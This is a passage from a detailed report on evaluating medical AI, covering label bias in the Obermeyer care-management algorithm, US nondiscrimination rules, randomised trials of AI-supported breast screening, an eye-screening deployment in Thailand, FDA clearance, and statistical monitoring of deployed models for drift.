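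The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Spending was a defensible thing to predict. Insurers record it precisely for every patient, while health has no single agreed measure. Sicker people generally receive more treatment, so cost and need rise together, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The rest of the industry also predicted spending. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

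But an illness only generates spending if the patient gets treatment. Even insured patients may distrust doctors, lack transport to the clinic or be unable to take time off work, and doctors may treat some patients differently from others. Spending then understates need, most of all for the groups with the poorest access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The overall averages concealed this gap. Black patients cost 12% more than white patients overall, but they also had 58% more active chronic illnesses.

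Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five would each cost $8,000 a year. A model that predicts cost perfectly would give them the same score, even though the Black patient has more illnesses. More data or a better model would not fix this error, because the label measures cost instead of illness.

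### Why the usual tests would have passed it

The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. A developer or hospital running the standard checks on these patients' data would have found little wrong with the algorithm.

1. **Accuracy on held-out records.** The evaluator compares predicted with actual spending. A similar cost model that the researchers trained themselves did well on this test: the 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending.
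2. **External validation.** The evaluator repeats the comparison at another hospital. If access to care is unequal there too, spending understates need in the same way, and the model passes again.
3. **Inputs.** The evaluator looks for race among the variables and does not find it.
4. **Selection rates.** Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 18% of those the algorithm put forward automatically. They were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be chosen, so the algorithm might even seem to favour them.
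5. **Calibration by group.** The evaluator checks whether Black and white patients with the same score go on to cost the same. They very nearly did, as the first two rows below show.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Spending the next year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

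The problem is visible only in the last row. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

### Comparing the scores with illness

The check that exposes the fault is also a calibration test, but it uses a measure of the quantity the hospital cares about. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, the test asks whether

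E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white],

that is, whether patients with equal scores are equally ill on average, whatever their race. The evaluator first states the intended quantity in words, here the need for care. The next step is to find several measures of it that do not depend on the label, sort patients into bands by score, and compare the groups within each band. The bands around the decision thresholds matter most, because there a small change in score changes what happens to the patient.

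Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness using the number of active chronic illnesses and a set of test results. Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, higher cholesterol, poorer kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score. Clinical trials and long-term studies suggest that the difference in blood pressure corresponds to a 7.6% difference in the death rate, and the difference in blood sugar to a 30% difference. The researchers also checked whether the care programme had improved these measures, which would have distorted the comparison, and ruled out a large effect.

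A simulation expressed the gap in programme places by replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of automatic selections rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase illustrates the size of the bias, but it is a poor forecast of what a better algorithm would do, because the simulation brought in sicker Black patients but no sicker white ones, and it used patients' actual illness, which a real model would have had to predict.

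Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor's review will make up for a badly chosen label.

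### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
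|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The model became clearly worse at finding patients with high total costs, but hardly worse at finding those with high avoidable costs. Care management seems to work mainly by preventing emergencies, and it raises some other costs, such as primary care, so a hospital that wants to prevent emergencies has little reason to predict total cost. Whether it should predict avoidable costs or illness is less clear and depends on what it wants the programme to achieve.

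After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. The problem extended well beyond one hospital: at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The two teams then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

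This is good evidence that a developer can fix such a fault without redesigning the whole model. The 84% figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the new label included a measure of health and the teams also used one to judge the result. Blood pressure or blood sugar would have been a more independent test. The figure also describes only how the new scores would rank past patients, not whether anyone became healthier as a result.

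### Every label is a proxy

The replacement label arguably has the same defect. A patient's record lists a chronic illness only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls measurement bias inevitable and cites underdiagnosis as an example. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that diagnoses reflect clinicians' judgement and local resources as well as disease. Physical measurements can be biased too. Pulse oximeters, finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, are less accurate for some racial groups.

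The objection is correct, but some labels are still better than others. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true difference in illness at a given score is larger than the 26% in the study, so the count of illnesses revealed the fault despite its own bias. Using measures that go wrong for different reasons also helps. A billing practice that distorts spending has no effect on a blood test, so when diagnoses and five kinds of test result agree, a shared error is a less likely explanation. Both diagnoses and test results still miss patients who never visit a clinic.

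A deeper problem is that the hospital wants to enrol the patients whom the programme will help most, but assumes that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Some very ill patients may gain little from an extra nurse, while someone with uncontrolled diabetes may gain a lot. Relabelling past records cannot fully settle who would benefit most. That would take a comparison of similar patients with and without the programme, ideally a randomised one.

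*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, published in 2025, presents AEquity, a method meant to make the choice of label easier to audit. It measures how readily a model can learn a given label for each group. The researchers applied it to total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness, using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. They report that it identified the least biased of these labels even with a sample that small, which would be useful to small hospitals. However, they already knew which label was least biased in this case, and the method can only compare labels that somebody has thought to collect.

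*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers a test of whether a model predicts its intended quantity. A score has discriminant validity if it can be distinguished from measures of other things. For example, a score for illness should be distinguishable from a score for spending. If a model fails the test, its developers need to reconsider what they asked it to predict, regardless of its fairness results. It seems right to check this before fairness, because a model can treat groups equally by a statistical standard and still predict the wrong thing.

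Inputs can also record access to care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These predictors have little to do with strokes and mainly identify people who use a lot of health care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies how the choice of inputs affects which patients are selected in the care management case. A hospital should therefore ask what the inputs measure even after choosing a better label. The section on the Workday lawsuit discusses a related difficulty that employers face with job performance ratings.

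### The duty under Section 1557

The 2024 rule on decision tools from the previous section, 45 CFR 92.210, implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), published in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, forbids hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make ongoing reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination, but only for tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

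The definition covers any tool that supports clinical decisions. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that this includes even flowcharts for sorting patients by urgency. The care management algorithm would probably qualify, because doctors used its scores when deciding whom to enrol. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that many other health care tools fall outside the definition.

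The rule does not fit the Obermeyer case well, because the duty to identify risky tools depends on their inputs and the fault here was in the label. A hospital would have had to identify this algorithm because it used age and sex, and might then have discovered the racial bias while trying to reduce the risk. If the developer had left out age and sex as well, the algorithm could have been just as biased without triggering the duties to identify tools and reduce risk. The general ban would still have applied, but it does not require a hospital to test anything. The rule also does not define a reasonable effort. A sensible interpretation would include comparing scores with several measures of illness, by group.

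The rule was still in effect in July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider 2024 regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions "remain in force".

A later change may matter more for algorithms. On July 23, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for disparate impact under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. The developer of the care management algorithm excluded race and seems to have intended no discrimination, so a similar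 case would be hard to bring under the new Title VI rules.

The change's effect on Section 1557 is unclear. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) says the change is limited to Title VI. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* describes Section 1557 as one of several later laws that adopted a disparate impact model, and CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, reports that plaintiffs have brought disparate impact claims under Section 1557. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI and uses the same enforcement procedures, so the department or a court might interpret the two in the same way.

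The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the duty. It can investigate complaints, seek a settlement and ultimately move to cut off federal funds. Shortly before the duty took effect in May 2025, the American College of Radiology warned that the office's intentions had become less clear after a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance on compliance. The office still uses Section 1557. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations of that law and of Title VI at Duke's medical school, in a case about student admissions.

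## Breast screening: testing AI in a randomised trial

Studies of past records can show that a model ranks patients well or predicts the wrong thing, but not whether patients do better once staff use it. Breast screening has some of the best evidence on that question. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022.

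Breast screening is well suited to a trial. European programmes regularly invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two radiologists usually read each one. Registries record who later develops cancer, so researchers can follow the women without arranging extra visits. The programmes also have a reason to try AI, because radiologists are scarce and nearly all the mammograms they read are normal.

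### How the AI sorted the scans

In the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored below 10, and two read each scan that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were meant to view only after reading the scan themselves. Radiologists were told to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

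A computer assigned each scan to a group after the radiographer had taken it, so neither the woman nor the radiographer could influence the assignment. The radiologists knew which group each scan was in, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. The software failed to analyse 342 scans. These scans got the usual double reading, but the researchers still counted the women in the AI group, so the results cover the whole procedure, including software failures. Only 172 women declined to take part.

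Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with the earlier counts.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
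| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. They probably saved less than 44% of their reading time, because most of the eliminated readings were second readings of low-risk scans, which tend to be quick. The radiologists also often overruled the software. They recalled only 39% of the women in its highest risk category, which helps explain why the number of false alarms stayed about the same.

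ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, had calibrated the scores so that about 10% of scans would score 10, but only 7.2% did in the trial. Fewer scans therefore got a second reader than the design implied.

### Why interval cancers matter

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Some are tumours that radiologists overlooked, and others grew quickly after the scan. Interval cancers are often more aggressive or advanced than cancers found at screening, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

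Counting the cancers found at screening is not enough, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding more of these, known as overdiagnosis, means more women are treated unnecessarily. If the extra cancers are dangerous ones caught early, fewer women should later be diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds (interval cancers). Deaths from breast cancer would be a more decisive outcome, but a trial would need far more women and many more years to detect a difference.

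MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new procedure is no more than slightly worse than the old one. This design is sensible when the new procedure has some other advantage, in this case less work for radiologists. The researchers set the limit in advance at a 20% increase in interval cancers. Since the rate without AI was 1.76 per 1,000 women, that increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Whether the reduction in work would justify that increase is a value judgement.

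The interval cancer rate with AI was 1.55 per 1,000, which was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was just below 1.20, the limit for showing non-inferiority, but it would have had to be below 1 to show that AI reduced interval cancers. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. ecancer reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, which is too strong a claim for a difference of 11 women. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but chance could explain them too.

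Confirming a true 12% fall in interval cancers would take a much larger trial, with roughly 570,000 women in each group by a standard calculation. Better reading can also prevent only some of these cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Only 31% showed a visible sign of cancer in hindsight. If that is typical, a 12% fall would be a good part of what better reading could achieve.

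The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two thirds of it comes from extra detection alone. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers raises it even if no interval cancer is prevented. With its 338 cancers found at screening and the control group's 93 interval cancers, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78%.

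In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have made the groups about equally ill, so most of the extra 65 were probably either caught early or overdiagnosed. The tumour types are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ tumours than the control group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, which usually grows slowly. The next screening round should help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, because if AI found cancers early, the AI group should then have fewer left to find.

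### Other scanners, countries and ways of reading

MASAI used one AI product and one model of scanner in one region of Sweden. The 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, recalled about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women invited had an immigrant background.

The best evidence from a wider range of sites comes from Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, with five makes of scanner and 119 radiologists. The software, Vara, labels scans that it rates as clearly normal. If a radiologist passes a scan that it rates as highly suspicious, it displays an alert prompting a second look. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7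 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was about the same.

The German study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, which made the scans read with and without it hard to compare. Some used it for scans the AI had labelled normal and switched to their old software for harder ones, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that adjusted for who read each scan and how the AI had labelled it. The recall rate with AI was clearly higher before the adjustment (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and slightly lower after it. The researchers' checks support the adjustment, but a randomised trial would not have depended on it so heavily.

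The German results also leave more doubt about overdiagnosis. Detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, but about 0.6 of that increase was in situ cancer, and the rise in invasive cancers was small enough to be chance. Eisemann and colleagues had no figures yet on interval cancers, and some of the researchers work for Vara's maker. The study is good evidence that AI can raise detection across many sites and scanners, but weaker evidence that women benefit.

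The time between screenings also matters, because a longer gap gives a missed tumour more time to grow. MASAI followed women for two years, while Britain screens every three years. A British trial called EDITH will test AI with the three-year gap. It began in November 2026 with a budget of £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

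*Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the ISRCTN registry entry for the EDITH trial, describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial will compare the usual two readers with two uses of AI: replacing the second reader, and sorting scans much as in MASAI. Each centre will use one AI product chosen at random, and a separate test will compare the products on each make of scanner. The results should therefore be more useful to a buyer of a different product or scanner. The first analysis will cover only detection and recalls. Recruitment runs until late 2028, so complete three-year figures on interval cancers can't be available before late 2031.

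The Swedish result is hardest to apply in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan. MASAI saved work by removing second readings, which American clinics mostly don't do. It also didn't compare one radiologist using AI with one working alone, which is the choice an American clinic faces. The US PRISM trial makes that comparison. According to Veeva's *Impact of artificial intelligence on breast cancer screening*, the trial has a target of 400,000 patients, and a computer determines within minutes of each scan whether the radiologist will see the AI's output. The radiologist can't add AI to a scan assigned to the other group, which avoids the problem in the German study. PRISM uses Transpara in five states and has a $16 million grant, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*.

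AI can also help decide who needs a different test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which women with a clear mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9% were randomly assigned to have an MRI scan or not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who had the MRI. Because every woman in the trial had a high AI score, the result shows that MRI helps the women the AI picks out, but not whether another way of choosing them would have worked as well.

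### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

An earlier project in Thailand shows that a model with good laboratory results can still run into many problems in a working clinic. Google had built a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, from photographs of the eye. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested it on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. It identified 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the human graders, and its specificity was similar to theirs.

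Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system at 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months. Patients with rejected images were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work even if their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because each photograph had to reach a remote server.

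The 2019 test could not have revealed any of this, because it included only photographs good enough to grade. In MASAI, by comparison, the software scored all but 0.7% of scans. Mammography units use standard equipment and trained radiographers, while the Thai nurses took eye photographs in between their other work.

Later results were better. Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) used the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, against 85% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images, and both had a specificity of about 95%. So the model could be useful in Thailand despite the early trouble. But the study had no comparison group screened in the usual way, so it can't show whether the system saved anyone's sight.

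### What US clearance requires

Most AI devices enter the US market without a new trial, through a route called 510(k) after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer picks a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. For software that reads scans, the evidence is typically a test on stored images, sometimes with a study in which radiologists read the same images with and without the software.

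This route requires less because it assumes that the main questions were already settled for the predicate. That assumption is reasonable for a new model of thermometer but less convincing for AI, because two programs with the same intended use can perform very differently, as the two versions of Epic's sepsis model did. The predicate may also have entered the market by comparison with an older device, so a whole line of products can exist without anyone having tested whether patients benefit.

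This helps explain why the PLOS Digital Health review by Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Only 12 devices had posted trial results, and only three had been tested for their effect on patients' health. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues also warn that poorer countries often treat FDA clearance as sufficient and import devices that nobody has tested on their own patients.

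The figure of three in 1,357 somewhat exaggerates the problem. Some of these devices only sharpen an image or measure an organ, and few people would demand a trial that measures deaths for those. The FDA's list also counts many new versions of existing products separately. But even if only a few hundred of the devices influenced important decisions, 34 would be a small number. Clearance also gives buyers little help in telling products apart, because Transpara has it and so do products that haven't been tested in a trial.

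### Are trials too slow for software?

Developers can reply that trials take years, cost millions and test software that is out of date by the time the results appear. MASAI supports the points about time and outdated software. It tested version 1.7 of Transpara and enrolled its first woman in April 2021. Its main result appeared in January 2026, when a newer version was already available.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on stored scans from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the outcome MASAI was designed to measure, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The update therefore gives little reason to discard the Swedish result, though another update might change more.

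The cost looks more manageable per person. EDITH's budget is about £15 per woman and PRISM's is $40 per patient, because both trials add randomisation to screening that would happen anyway. A small company still can't easily raise £10 million, and it has little incentive to try, since a rival could cite its product as a predicate and skip the trial. Public money partly funded MASAI, which seems the right model where a health service could save so much work. Trials would be harder to run for rare diseases, or where no registry records what happens to patients.

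Running a new trial for every update would be impractical and probably unnecessary. Developers could test each new version on stored scans from the original trial, and hospitals could monitor it in use. The FDA can also approve some updates in advance, as the next section explains. But stored scans cannot show how radiologists respond to the software, and their response may have changed during MASAI even though the software did not. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the AI better, though chance could also have contributed.

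The case for a new trial is much stronger when the software's job changes. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans that Vara labelled normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 57%, and detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in those scans, which would have been missed if nobody had read them. The MASAI trial doesn't justify leaving scans unread either, because at least one radiologist read every scan in that trial.

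## Medical AI after deployment: detecting when performance changes

A trial tests one version of a product on the patients and equipment at the time, and both soon change. In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed them in almost every hospital at once, creating a natural experiment in whether hospitals notice when an AI system starts to behave differently.

The University of Michigan switched off alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, report this in a letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They write that the alerts had become spurious because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

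The evidence for that explanation is fairly thin. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. But the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The researchers did not measure accuracy. It does seem clear that Michigan paused the alerts because its nurses complained about how many there were.

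In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) reported a more controlled test, using 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario, and a model that looks for 14 conditions. They tracked the model's AUROC through the first wave of COVID-19, using labels that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports. They also tested, without labels, whether recent X-rays and the model's outputs for them still resembled earlier ones.

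The AUROC barely changed. Comparing images and outputs detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect a change in the patients. But a hospital mainly wants to know whether the model still works, and on the 14 conditions it apparently did. None of the 14 was COVID-19, so the steady AUROC did not show how well the model worked for patients with the new disease, but the drift alarm gave staff a reason to check.

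### Faults found in routine use

Many of the faults hospitals have since found are more mundane. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging tools that it built itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. One of the most useful measures was the number of runs, which fell to zero for two tools. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. Tracking accuracy would not have caught this, because the tool was producing no results to check.

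Another Mayo tool, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing on scans from a new type of CT scanner. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes per case when the tool failed, compared with 19 when it worked. Each failure looked different to the staff who reported it, but the team compared the failures in its annual review and found the cause. The new scanners often produced larger images and thinner slices than the tool could handle. The team stopped sending it such images and developed a new model.

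For *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Noori, Boussina and colleagues logged the predictions of a system in Bern that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Doctors had noticed frequent alarms just after admission, and the log confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when a doctor is usually paying close attention anyway. The hospital now withholds those alarms. The log also showed that the predicted risk fell as a patient's last blood test got older, even for patients who were about to deteriorate. Staff could not have seen this fault at the bedside.

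Detectors of brain haemorrhage are harder to monitor, because hospitals usually buy them as closed products and need a radiologist to establish which patients had a bleed. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports results for three detectors over more than 15 months of routine use. Sensitivity ranged from 93% to 97%, and specificity from 75% to 92%. These overall figures can't show drift, because a detector that missed 2% of bleeds at the start and 8% at the end could have the same overall sensitivity as one that missed 5% throughout.

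Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tried to check an FDA-cleared detector without relying on a radiologist's answer. They trained five other models to read the same head scans and counted how many agreed with the detector. The detector was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of those, but all five made the same error on the other 138, nearly a quarter of the total errors. Most of these 138 scans involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled blood. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track the level of agreement over time, because a change might indicate drift. They did not test this, and a new scanner might well cause all six models to make the same errors.

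### Testing whether the inputs have changed

The standard method is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same population. For a single number such as age, a hospital can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This finds the age at which the share of old patients below it differs most from the share of new patients below it, and asks whether chance could produce so large a gap. Images need more preparation, and Kore and colleagues took these steps:

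1. They used an autoencoder to compress each X-ray into 512 numbers.
2. They measured the distance between the old and new sets of numbers with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when two sets are alike.
3. They pooled the two sets, split the pool at random into two new groups, measured the distance again, and repeated this many times.
4. They took the share of random splits that gave a distance at least as large as the real one. If that share, the p-value, was below 5%, they counted it as drift.

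Whether the test detects a change depends heavily on the number of images. When Kore and colleagues added more men to the new set, the test detected a 40% addition with 4,000 images in each set, but it detected nothing with 500. A small hospital may take months to produce 4,000 chest X-rays. The result also depended on the patients' age. The test detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but it took a 30% addition to detect a change for patients over 65, and the researchers could not explain why.

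But frequent testing produces false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 inputs every week at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm a week even if nothing has changed. It can set a stricter level or wait for two alarms in a row, but then it will take longer to notice real changes.

### The population stability index

Banks have long used a simpler measure to check whether loan applicants still resemble those on whom a scoring model was built, and medical researchers have borrowed it. The population stability index (PSI) sorts people into bands and compares the share in each band then and now:

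PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose a hospital sorts patients into three bands by risk score.

| Score band | At launch | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the customary scale, on which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. The hospital's value of 0.063 would not count as a substantial change on either scale. Yet the high band has grown by half, so if every high score triggers an alert, nurses now get 50% more alerts.

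The sepsis alerts of 2020 show the same weakness. If the 24 hospitals had sorted their patients into two bands, those with an alert and those without, the index would have been about 0.10. That barely reaches the first alarm level, even though the share of patients with alerts more than doubled. Finer bands would have given a higher figure, because merging bands can only lower the index.

Whether 0.063 could be due to chance depends on the number of patients. When nothing has changed, the index approximately follows the distribution

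PSI ~ (1/n + 1/m) × χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom,

according to *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples and B is the number of bands. With three bands and 100 patients in each sample, chance alone will push the index above 0.12 one time in 20, so 0.063 is unremarkable. With 1,000 patients in each, the corresponding figure is 0.012, and the shift is almost certainly real.

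The customary thresholds for the population stability index ignore sample size. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) reports that they too often indicate that a model needs rebuilding when samples are small, and not often enough when samples are large. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, had already pointed out that people use them without considering error rates. A hospital would do better to calculate how much the index is expected to vary by chance, and to decide separately how large a change would matter to its staff.

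Even when a shift is certainly real, its cause isn't obvious. The high band may have grown because patients are sicker, in which case the model may be working perfectly, or because the laboratory changed the units of a blood test, in which case the scores are wrong. The index can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use outcomes. For the same reason, an index of zero doesn't prove that the model is still accurate, since the real risk of the patients in each band may have changed.

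### Estimating prevalence from the outputs

Monitoring a model's outputs is cheap, and it ignores changes in the inputs that make no difference to the scores. With one further assumption, a hospital can also use the outputs to estimate how common the condition has become. The flagged patients are a mixture of true cases and false alarms, so if the sensitivity and specificity are known,

prevalence = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate),

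where the false alarm rate is 1 − specificity. The invented model in the first section had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%. At the general hospital it flagged 13% of patients. If that share rises to 15.4%, the formula gives (15.4 − 12) / (60 − 12), or about 7%, so the complication seems to have become more than three times as common.

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, which is true if only the prevalence has changed. If a new blood analyser lowered the specificity to 85% while the prevalence stayed at 2%, the model would flag about 15.9% of patients, and the formula would wrongly estimate the prevalence at 8%. A hospital that had applied the method to its sepsis alerts in April 2020 might have wrongly concluded that bacterial sepsis had surged. The estimate is a good reason to check some diagnoses, but it is not reliable enough to replace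 those checks.

### Control charts on checked cases

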